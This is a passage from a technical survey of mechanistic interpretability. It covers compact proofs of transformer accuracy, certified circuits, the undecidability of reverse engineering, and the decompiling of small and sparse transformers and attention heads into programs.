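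The terms in a trained network won't cancel so neatly, so the researcher would draw a small region around each cluster and prove that every point in it moves to the correct next region. With four clusters and three possible column totals, this takes twelve checks. If the update uses only ReLU units and linear layers, verification software can in principle decide each one exactly.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

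In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved statements directly about trained transformers. The models had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and were trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Across 151 models trained from different random starts, they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The explanation they started from has two parts. The attention head gives far more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and it copies whatever it attends to. From this they designed calculations on the weights. For each one, they proved once and for all that its result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running it on a particular model's weights then yields a guaranteed minimum, and the number of arithmetic operations serves as the length of the proof:

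| What the proof relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running all 64⁴ sequences | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treating attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also using how attention grows with the number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a better way of adding bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the model is right on the simple sequences related to a longer mixture, it is also right on the mixture. This shortens the check more as the input gets longer. Adding a fifth number to the input would make the exhaustive check about 80 times as long, but the second proof only about 1.6 times as long.

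The proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a score is f + g, and both depend on y. When y is 1, f is 0 and g is about 10. When y is 2, f is 10 and g is about 0. The sum is about 10 in both cases, but adding the separate minimums of f and g guarantees only about 0. The improved method first adds the average of g for each value of y to f, then subtracts the worst remaining variation. In the table, this raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with roughly the same number of operations.

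Worst-case bounds become loose when many small errors combine. A hundred independent errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine must allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the guaranteed bound became too loose to be useful, even though the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up to the worst case. An alternative is to estimate typical behaviour instead of proving a guarantee, which is close to the standard ARC set for its very small networks.

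In this task, a program that returns the maximum is always right, so the model's guaranteed accuracy is also the guaranteed rate at which its outputs match the program's. This guarantee doesn't limit how often interchange interventions could fail. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the simplified explanation more closely. The bound is therefore a useful measure of an explanation's quality, although one weak step in the proof can lower it even when the explanation is good.

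*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing both the accuracy and the simplicity of mechanistic explanations from any source. It also cites later papers on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues study larger networks but ask a narrower question: whether a circuit stays close to the full network for every image in a small neighbourhood around some chosen images. They combine the original network and a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at zero into one network, and give both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that their output scores never differ by more than a fixed tolerance. It does this by calculating limits on the values the combined network can produce anywhere in the neighbourhood, rather than by sampling images.

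They searched for circuits by removing one part at a time, and compared tests on sampled images with a proof at every step. The parts were neurons for MNIST and filters, small pattern detectors shared across the image, for the other datasets:

| Images | Circuits from sampling that hold everywhere nearby | Average parts, sampled and proved | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
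| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits hold everywhere by construction, because the search kept only removals it could certify. This made the circuits just one to three parts larger on average, but the search took thousands of times longer than sampling, which needed less than a third of a second.

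A second guarantee covers the replacement values that made the circuit scores discussed earlier so unreliable. The verifier checks the circuit against all values that the parts outside it could take for inputs in the neighbourhood. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this check, depending on the dataset. Certified searches took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

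Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a network's output is the XOR of several parts, and three of them hold x₂, x₁ and x₁, which together give x₂. Removing any one of the three breaks the result, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps them all, even though removing both copies of x₁ would leave x₂ intact. This can't happen if adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when passing means meeting both of their guarantees, provided that the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region and that the network can reach every combination of them. One pass of removals then leaves a circuit that contains no smaller passing one.

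All these experiments used vision models. The best verifiers now handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult to verify. Also, the result is a certified circuit rather than a program, so someone still has to find its variables and write the code.

### Why no method can work for every network

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, show that one formal version of the goal of proving or refuting a surrogate program for any network is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can achieve it in every case, so better software can't either.

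One definition of reverse engineering comes from neuroscience, where researchers often want to understand a circuit so they can repair it. Someone has reverse engineered a system if they can supply a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes that would produce that behaviour. Each change alters what one node computes at one moment. The program must be short so that it can't store every answer in advance.

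The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a universal reverse-engineering method existed. We could give it any system and ask for the smallest set of changes that would produce the desired behaviour. The answer would be "no changes" exactly when the system already behaved that way. The method could therefore decide whether any given system has the desired behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out. The result holds even without the length limit.

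The theorem applies only to a class of systems rich enough to run any computer program. Recurrent networks belong to that class if their activations can be fractions of unlimited precision and they can run without a time limit. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for the whole class. Gurushankar and Grover solve several individual cases, including a grid that passes a message along its diagonal. A simple rule for redirecting the message to another node lists the nodes between that node and the diagonal, and the rule stays short however large the grid becomes.

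If the nodes can hold only finitely many values, the system is equivalent to a finite automaton. This is true of every network on a real computer, because its numbers have a fixed number of bits. A contract with a maximum input length also leaves only finitely many cases. The remaining obstacle is the amount of work. Two 32-bit hidden numbers allow up to 2⁶⁴ states, so if we knew nothing more about the hand-built adder, the rule of m + n − 2 would require testing it on strings of about 18 quintillion columns. Knowing that it visits only four states reduces this to six columns.

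## What has been recovered from transformers

Transformers have no single hidden state to tabulate, so extracting programs from them takes different tools. Researchers have extracted programs from ordinary transformers with up to four layers, transformers redesigned to make extraction easier, and individual attention heads in language models.

### Ordinary small transformers

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on one task each and translated them into a dialect of RASP, a programming language modelled on transformers. In this dialect, `select` scores how well two positions match, `aggregate` takes a weighted average over positions, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols. An element-wise function replaces each MLP.

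The translation keeps symbols and positions apart. At the bottom of the network, the vector at each position is a part t for the symbol plus a part p for the position. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying two such sums. Leaving out the head's own weights, the product splits into four terms:

(t + p)·(t′ + p′) = t·t′ + t·p′ + p·t′ + p·p′

Each term becomes a table that a person can read. The t·t′ table, for example, lists how strongly each symbol attends to every other symbol. The head's output splits in the same way, into the shares of each symbol and each position among the places it attended to. Later layers build on these shares, so most variables keep readable units.

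Layer normalisation makes a transformer harder to translate into a program because it divides each vector by that vector's own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues replace this with multiplication by trained constants that are the same for every input. If one vector is twice another, normalisation makes them practically equal, but a fixed multiplier leaves one twice as large. A network that depends on this equalising effect can't be translated this way.

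When the replacement works, the translation is exact but very long. A network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines:

- Each head needs four comparisons and two averages, which makes 24 lines.
- This gives ten variables (the original two and eight averages), and the MLP needs a separate function of each, which makes 10 lines.
- There are now 20 variables, and each needs a line that converts it into output scores.
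- Two more lines add a constant and make the prediction.

Each additional layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A head compares every variable at one position with every variable at another, so the number of comparisons grows a hundredfold. With four layers, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues prune the longer programs without ever writing them out in full. They first use trained gates to prune connections between whole components, since each connection stands for many lines. They then split what is left into finer pieces and prune again. Finally, they try to replace the surviving matrices and functions with named primitives, such as "same symbol" or "previous position".

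They trained networks of both sizes to find the most frequent letter in a string. Both came down to equivalent three-line programs. With the names changed for readability, the program is:

```
share      = aggregate(select = none, value = token)
scores     = project(share, letters = same, markers = excluded)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The first line has no `select`, so it averages over all positions so far with equal weight. The string o, b, r, o has six positions, counting the marker at each end, so o has a share of 2/6 and each other symbol has 1/6. The second line gives each letter a score proportional to its share and rules out the markers, which would otherwise tie with the letter in a string of length one. The last line turns the scores into probabilities, and o gets the highest.

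A seven-line program copies a string in which no symbol repeats. Each position first records the symbol just before it. The program then finds the position whose recorded symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol there. When copying 1, 3, 4, 2, it outputs 4 after 3 because the position holding 4 has recorded a 3. If 3 occurred twice, two positions would match, and the program would have no way to choose between them. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, and theorists had proposed it for this task, but here the pipeline recovered it automatically.

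The program for brackets nested up to four deep also starts with an equal average over all tokens so far. An average loses the length of the string, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share gives the length. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, their shares are 2/4 and 1/4, and the marker's share is 1/4. The depth is (2/4 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1. A learned function of the three shares allows another opening bracket if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the marker's share.

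### Where the translation succeeded

The networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and the tests went up to 150. A translation succeeded if some pruned program reached the 90% match that Huang and colleagues require. These are the results for the network that generalised best on each task:

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs? | Networks decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 of 8 |
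| Algorithmic tasks | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages | No | 0 of 3 |

The algorithmic tasks showed the same pattern when the researchers included other networks and snapshots taken during training. They could decompile all 13 that were at least 90% accurate on the longest strings, and none of the other 18. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because 11 of the 31 are snapshots from two training runs. Also, the network trained on binary addition got only 50% of inputs right even at the training lengths, so its failure has little to do with generalising to longer inputs.

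For five formal languages, the network generalised but the method could not decode it into a short program. One of these languages is brackets nested up to three deep. A short program for it certainly exists, because the method worked for depth limits of 2, 4 and 12. The network for a limit of 3 failed when the researchers made its normalisation linear.

Another consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A recurrent program can recognise these strings by storing the last symbol other than 2 in one variable. But earlier theoretical work showed that C-RASP, a more restricted relative of the language used here, can't express the rule. Whether a behaviour has a short program therefore depends partly on the programming language.

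Huang and colleagues tested whether the networks that failed to generalise were messy only on long strings. They took six that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and repeated the translation on those lengths alone. Three could now be decompiled. For the other three, making the normalisation linear still reduced the match to almost zero. In a separate test that left the normalisation intact, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections. This supports the view that they compute in a tangled way, though a computation can use many connections and still follow a simple rule.

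### What a 90% match leaves unexplained

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. How strict it is depends on the task, because a single wrong symbol makes the whole input count as a mismatch. A 90% match requires 90% agreement per symbol if the output has one symbol, but about 99.8% if it has 50 symbols and errors are independent.

The threshold can also hide errors that occur together. For most tasks, the test strings were spread evenly over the possible lengths, so a program could pass even if it was wrong on every string longer than about 135 symbols, although these experiments are about long strings.

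The network's mistakes also remain unexplained. The one-layer network for finding the most frequent letter was right on 98.4% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The three-line program is always right, so it must disagree with the network on the other 1.6%. The program could satisfy a contract that required only a correct account of the main mechanism, but a contract that also covered the network's errors would need a longer program.

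A successful translation isn't always fully readable. In the program for sorting numbers, one learned function had no primitive that could replace it. The researchers examined its output on sample inputs and concluded that it picks out the largest entry in a list of shares. One program for copying strings with repeated symbols keeps a variable with an entry for every possible triple of symbols, more than 4,000 in all.

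In one respect, though, the causal evidence is better than for most surrogate programs. Each variable comes from a known path through the network, so nobody had to search for an alignment map. The objection that a flexible map can make almost any program pass is therefore much weaker here. Pruning shows that the remaining paths are sufficient, but it can miss backup parts that the unaltered network also uses, because it replaces each removed input with a constant trained to preserve the output.

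### A transformer designed for extraction

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, changed the architecture instead. Their Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers at each position, and every component appends a new number to the list rather than mixing its result into a shared vector. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one position. Each small MLP takes two numbers from the list and returns one. These choices start as weighted blends of the options and are close to all-or-nothing by the end of training.

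This makes extraction fairly mechanical. For each head, the software checks whether it always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. PySR, the genetic search described earlier, finds a formula for each small MLP. The software then works backwards from the output and keeps only the components that the output depends on.

For a network that outputs whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code amounts to:

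```
previous = x[t-1]
m        = 3.57*(previous - 0.41)*(x[t] - 0.41) - 0.61
output   = -0.56*m + 0.17*x[t] + 0.17*previous
```

Multiplying this out gives approximately

output = 0.99·x[t] + 0.99·previous − 2.00·x[t]·previous + 0.01

which rounds to x + y − 2xy, the usual way to write xor as arithmetic. The symbols 0.41 and 0.61 had no meaning of their own. They cancel when the parts are combined, so a researcher who tried to interpret the MLP separately would have wasted the effort.

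Most of the tasks came from the MIPS benchmark for recurrent networks. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. The program for binary addition, which MIPS solved, was 99% accurate. The lowest accuracy was 2%, on a task about motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's basic operations can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so neither score covers the harder part of the benchmark. Their method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, which MIPS can't represent.

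Some tasks were also easier than their names suggest, because the network receives its own earlier answers as input when a task requires memory. Computing a running parity then requires only the last answer and the current bit. By contrast, the ordinary transformer that Huang and colleagues failed to decompile had to give the parity of a whole string at once.

The design limits what the network can learn, because each component reads so few numbers that combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input gets longer. The experiments used sequences of ten items and mostly one or two layers. Oversized networks still solved their tasks, but they produced longer programs because several heads learned to fetch the same value. A four-layer network trained to add the last two numbers produced 78 lines of code, which a penalty on the output weights cut to 22.

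### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a less drastic change and applied it to language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can interact with only a few others. Leo Gao later cited the circuits from these models in his defence of full understanding.

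They tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

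The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, whose sign determines the answer. This is already close to code:

```
position = where is_quote is positive
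kind     = quote_type[position]
output double mark if kind > 0, else single mark
```

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from this algorithm. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and produce an extra closing bracket, and a very long nested list should dilute the average and produce one too few. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors in the full model. Dilution would not affect the bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered, because it compares the shares with that of the start marker.

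These predictions are strong evidence for the account because they concern inputs the model gets wrong. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand and spent about a day on each, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple.

Training and running these sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, mainly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues had not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to be as capable as frontier models.

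Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Values with the same claimed meaning were interchangeable for some tasks but not others. They replaced the parts that a circuit leaves out with average values. In early experiments, they found that the test was much harder to pass with random values.

Their defence of averages is reasonable. If two prompts use the same variable name, swapping activations between them leaves the copying of that name intact, whereas replacing the activations with an average removes it. They also checked that deleting only the circuit badly damages performance. But a program based on one of these circuits would have to predict what happens when the omitted parts vary, and the published tests don't show that it would.

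### What altered networks show about ordinary ones

A program recovered from a redesigned network shows one way to solve the task with the parts available, but an ordinary network may solve it differently. For example, Zhang and colleagues' network normally computes the larger of two successive numbers as y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the MLPs, attention learned to copy the larger number directly.

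In another experiment, the network had learned to simulate a spring with the rule

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

When they hid the last two answers from it, it found

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two agree on every sequence once the initial values are set. They predict different results if a researcher changes y_{t−1} alone, because only the first rule uses it. To learn how an ordinary transformer does this task, a researcher would have to run that intervention on it.

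Weight-sparse models are closer to ordinary ones, and there is some direct evidence that the two share mechanisms. The long-list attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, although different bracket circuits could share this weakness because averaging is natural for any attention head. Sparse and ordinary models also do poorly at predicting the same words, about as consistently as two ordinary models do, but different algorithms could produce this similarity in behaviour.

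Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They then changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

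Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The results show that the ordinary model responds to a direction that the sparse model helped to find. They don't yet show that the two models compute the signal in the same steps, partly because training pushed the models to be translatable into each other. For now, the safest way to use a sparse circuit is to take a candidate variable and rule from it, then test them in the ordinary model with swaps that weren't used to train the bridge.

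### Programs for attention heads in language models

Researchers have written programs for only parts of language models that weren't altered to make them readable. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) produced programs for all 1,664 attention heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded where each head attended in a set of simple stories and gave a summary to a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4. The model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the head's attention weights. After one round of feedback, they added the better of the original and revised versions to a library, which cost about $150 to produce.

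A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights for every pair of words, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on one word and 0.3 on another, and the program puts everything on the first, the score is 0.7 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.54, although 70% of the attention is in the right place. The average score for Llama was 0.79, which means that about 88% of the attention is in the right place. The averages for TinyLlama and GPT-2 were 0.74 and 0.69, but an appendix to the paper gives 0.67 and 0.61 without explaining the difference. BERT, which can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, was harder to fit.

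These scores use the best program in the library for each head, which was rarely the one written for that head. In TinyLlama, a different program scored best for 99.9% of heads, and the programs written for the heads themselves averaged only 0.28. Many of the best programs are simple rules such as "attend to the first word". These rules may well be correct, but searching the library seems to have contributed more than the language model's analysis of individual heads.

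The researchers then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention weights, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by as little as 16%. A 16% rise means the model gives the actual next word about 14% less probability on average. Accuracy on six sets of questions did not fall significantly until they had replaced 30% to 40% of heads.

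As with any substitution test, the important comparison is with removing the heads altogether:

| Model | Effect on predicting the next word | Effect on answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Programs better than deletion at every level tested | Almost no difference until about half the heads are gone |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | No difference below about a quarter of heads | Almost no difference until about a third are gone |
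| Llama-3.2-3B | Programs better than deletion at every level tested | Programs better |

Hayes and colleagues suggest that many of the best-fitting heads are attention sinks, which mostly attend to the first word and contribute little, so they are easy to describe and to do without. The questions are also a fairly imprecise test. Each set had only 200 questions, so a single accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The claim that the method can "almost completely capture" the function of 30% to 40% of heads is therefore too strong for GPT-2 and TinyLlama. The perplexity results, especially for Llama, are better evidence that the programs capture something the model uses.

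Each program also predicts only where a head attends. The network's own weights still determine what information the head collects there and what it writes. Describing that part would require variables for the content of the vectors, and it is usually harder.

A program can also predict a head's attention without explaining how the head computes it. The head computes its attention weights from vectors produced by earlier layers, while the program computes them from the raw sentence, sometimes using spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard parsers are themselves trained neural networks. If a researcher changed an earlier layer's representation of which word is the subject, the head might attend elsewhere, but the program's output would stay the same. Programs that took the earlier layers' variables as inputs could pass this test and would be easier to combine into a larger program.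 When a program uses a spaCy parser, a strict limit on program size would also have to count the parser.

### Behaviour without a short program

Some behaviour has no short program for any method to find. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, so almost no list has a program that short. Much of the knowledge stored in a language model is like this. An athlete's name doesn't determine which sport they play, so the shortest program for recalling athletes' sports is roughly a table. Similarly, Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training data covers so much grammar and knowledge. They leave open whether language models contain short programs for particular tasks.

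Arithmetic can be done by a short program, but language models may not use one. In 2024, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models add and multiply with a "bag of heuristics". They found a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and make answers that fit the pattern more likely. Together, these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

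Here is an invented example of how such rules could find 36 + 59:

| Pattern in the input | Answers it supports |
|---|---|
| First number in the 30s, second in the 50s | 80 to 98 |
| Last digits 6 and 9 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| First number above 35, second above 55 | 92 or more |

Only 95 fits all three rules. Without the last rule, 85 and 95 would tie, and the network could output either. Covering every pair of two-digit numbers this way takes about 100 rules for the tens, 100 for the final digits and more for the carries. A surrogate program that followed the network's method would need all of these rules, even though column addition can be written in a few lines of code.

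Later work on language models supports part of this picture. Baeumel and colleagues found that some models look only one column ahead for a carry, which is also a partial rule that fails in predictable cases. The leading models of 2025 made carrying errors that looked largely independent from column to column, as we might expect if many imperfect signals were adding up. But neither result requires a long program. The one-column rule takes a couple of lines, and a program with a random element could reproduce the independent errors.

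There is also evidence that the separate rules are pieces of something more regular. Llama-3.1-8B, as described earlier, adds using a few circular coordinates. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 could be responding to the peak of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The small networks trained on modular addition show how this can work. A list of what each of their neurons does would look like a bag of heuristics, but a formula with five waves describes one such network well.

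So the number of neuron-level rules doesn't determine how long the program has to be. The list of heuristics and the short formula lead to different, testable predictions. If the network adds with waves, moving the state along one circle should change the answer by the same amount for all pairs of numbers, including pairs that no identified neuron responds to, whereas if it relies on separate rules, the effect should vary across ranges of numbers. The formula should also predict which sums the network gets wrong, since almost any accurate account will match the sums it gets right.

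Some abilities may have no short description at any level. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and say this would limit full reverse engineering. The three networks for which decompilation failed even at their training lengths may be small examples, although a different treatment of normalisation might still reveal a program.

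A plot of match accuracy against program length can help distinguish a short program from a lookup table. Huang and colleagues draw one for each network by varying how much they prune. For the most frequent letter, three lines are enough to pass, and millions more add very little accuracy. If accuracy instead rises gradually with each added rule, the program may be a lookup table. Other coordinates and another programming language are worth trying before accepting that, since the rule about the last symbol other than 2 cannot be written in C-RASP but takes one variable in Python.
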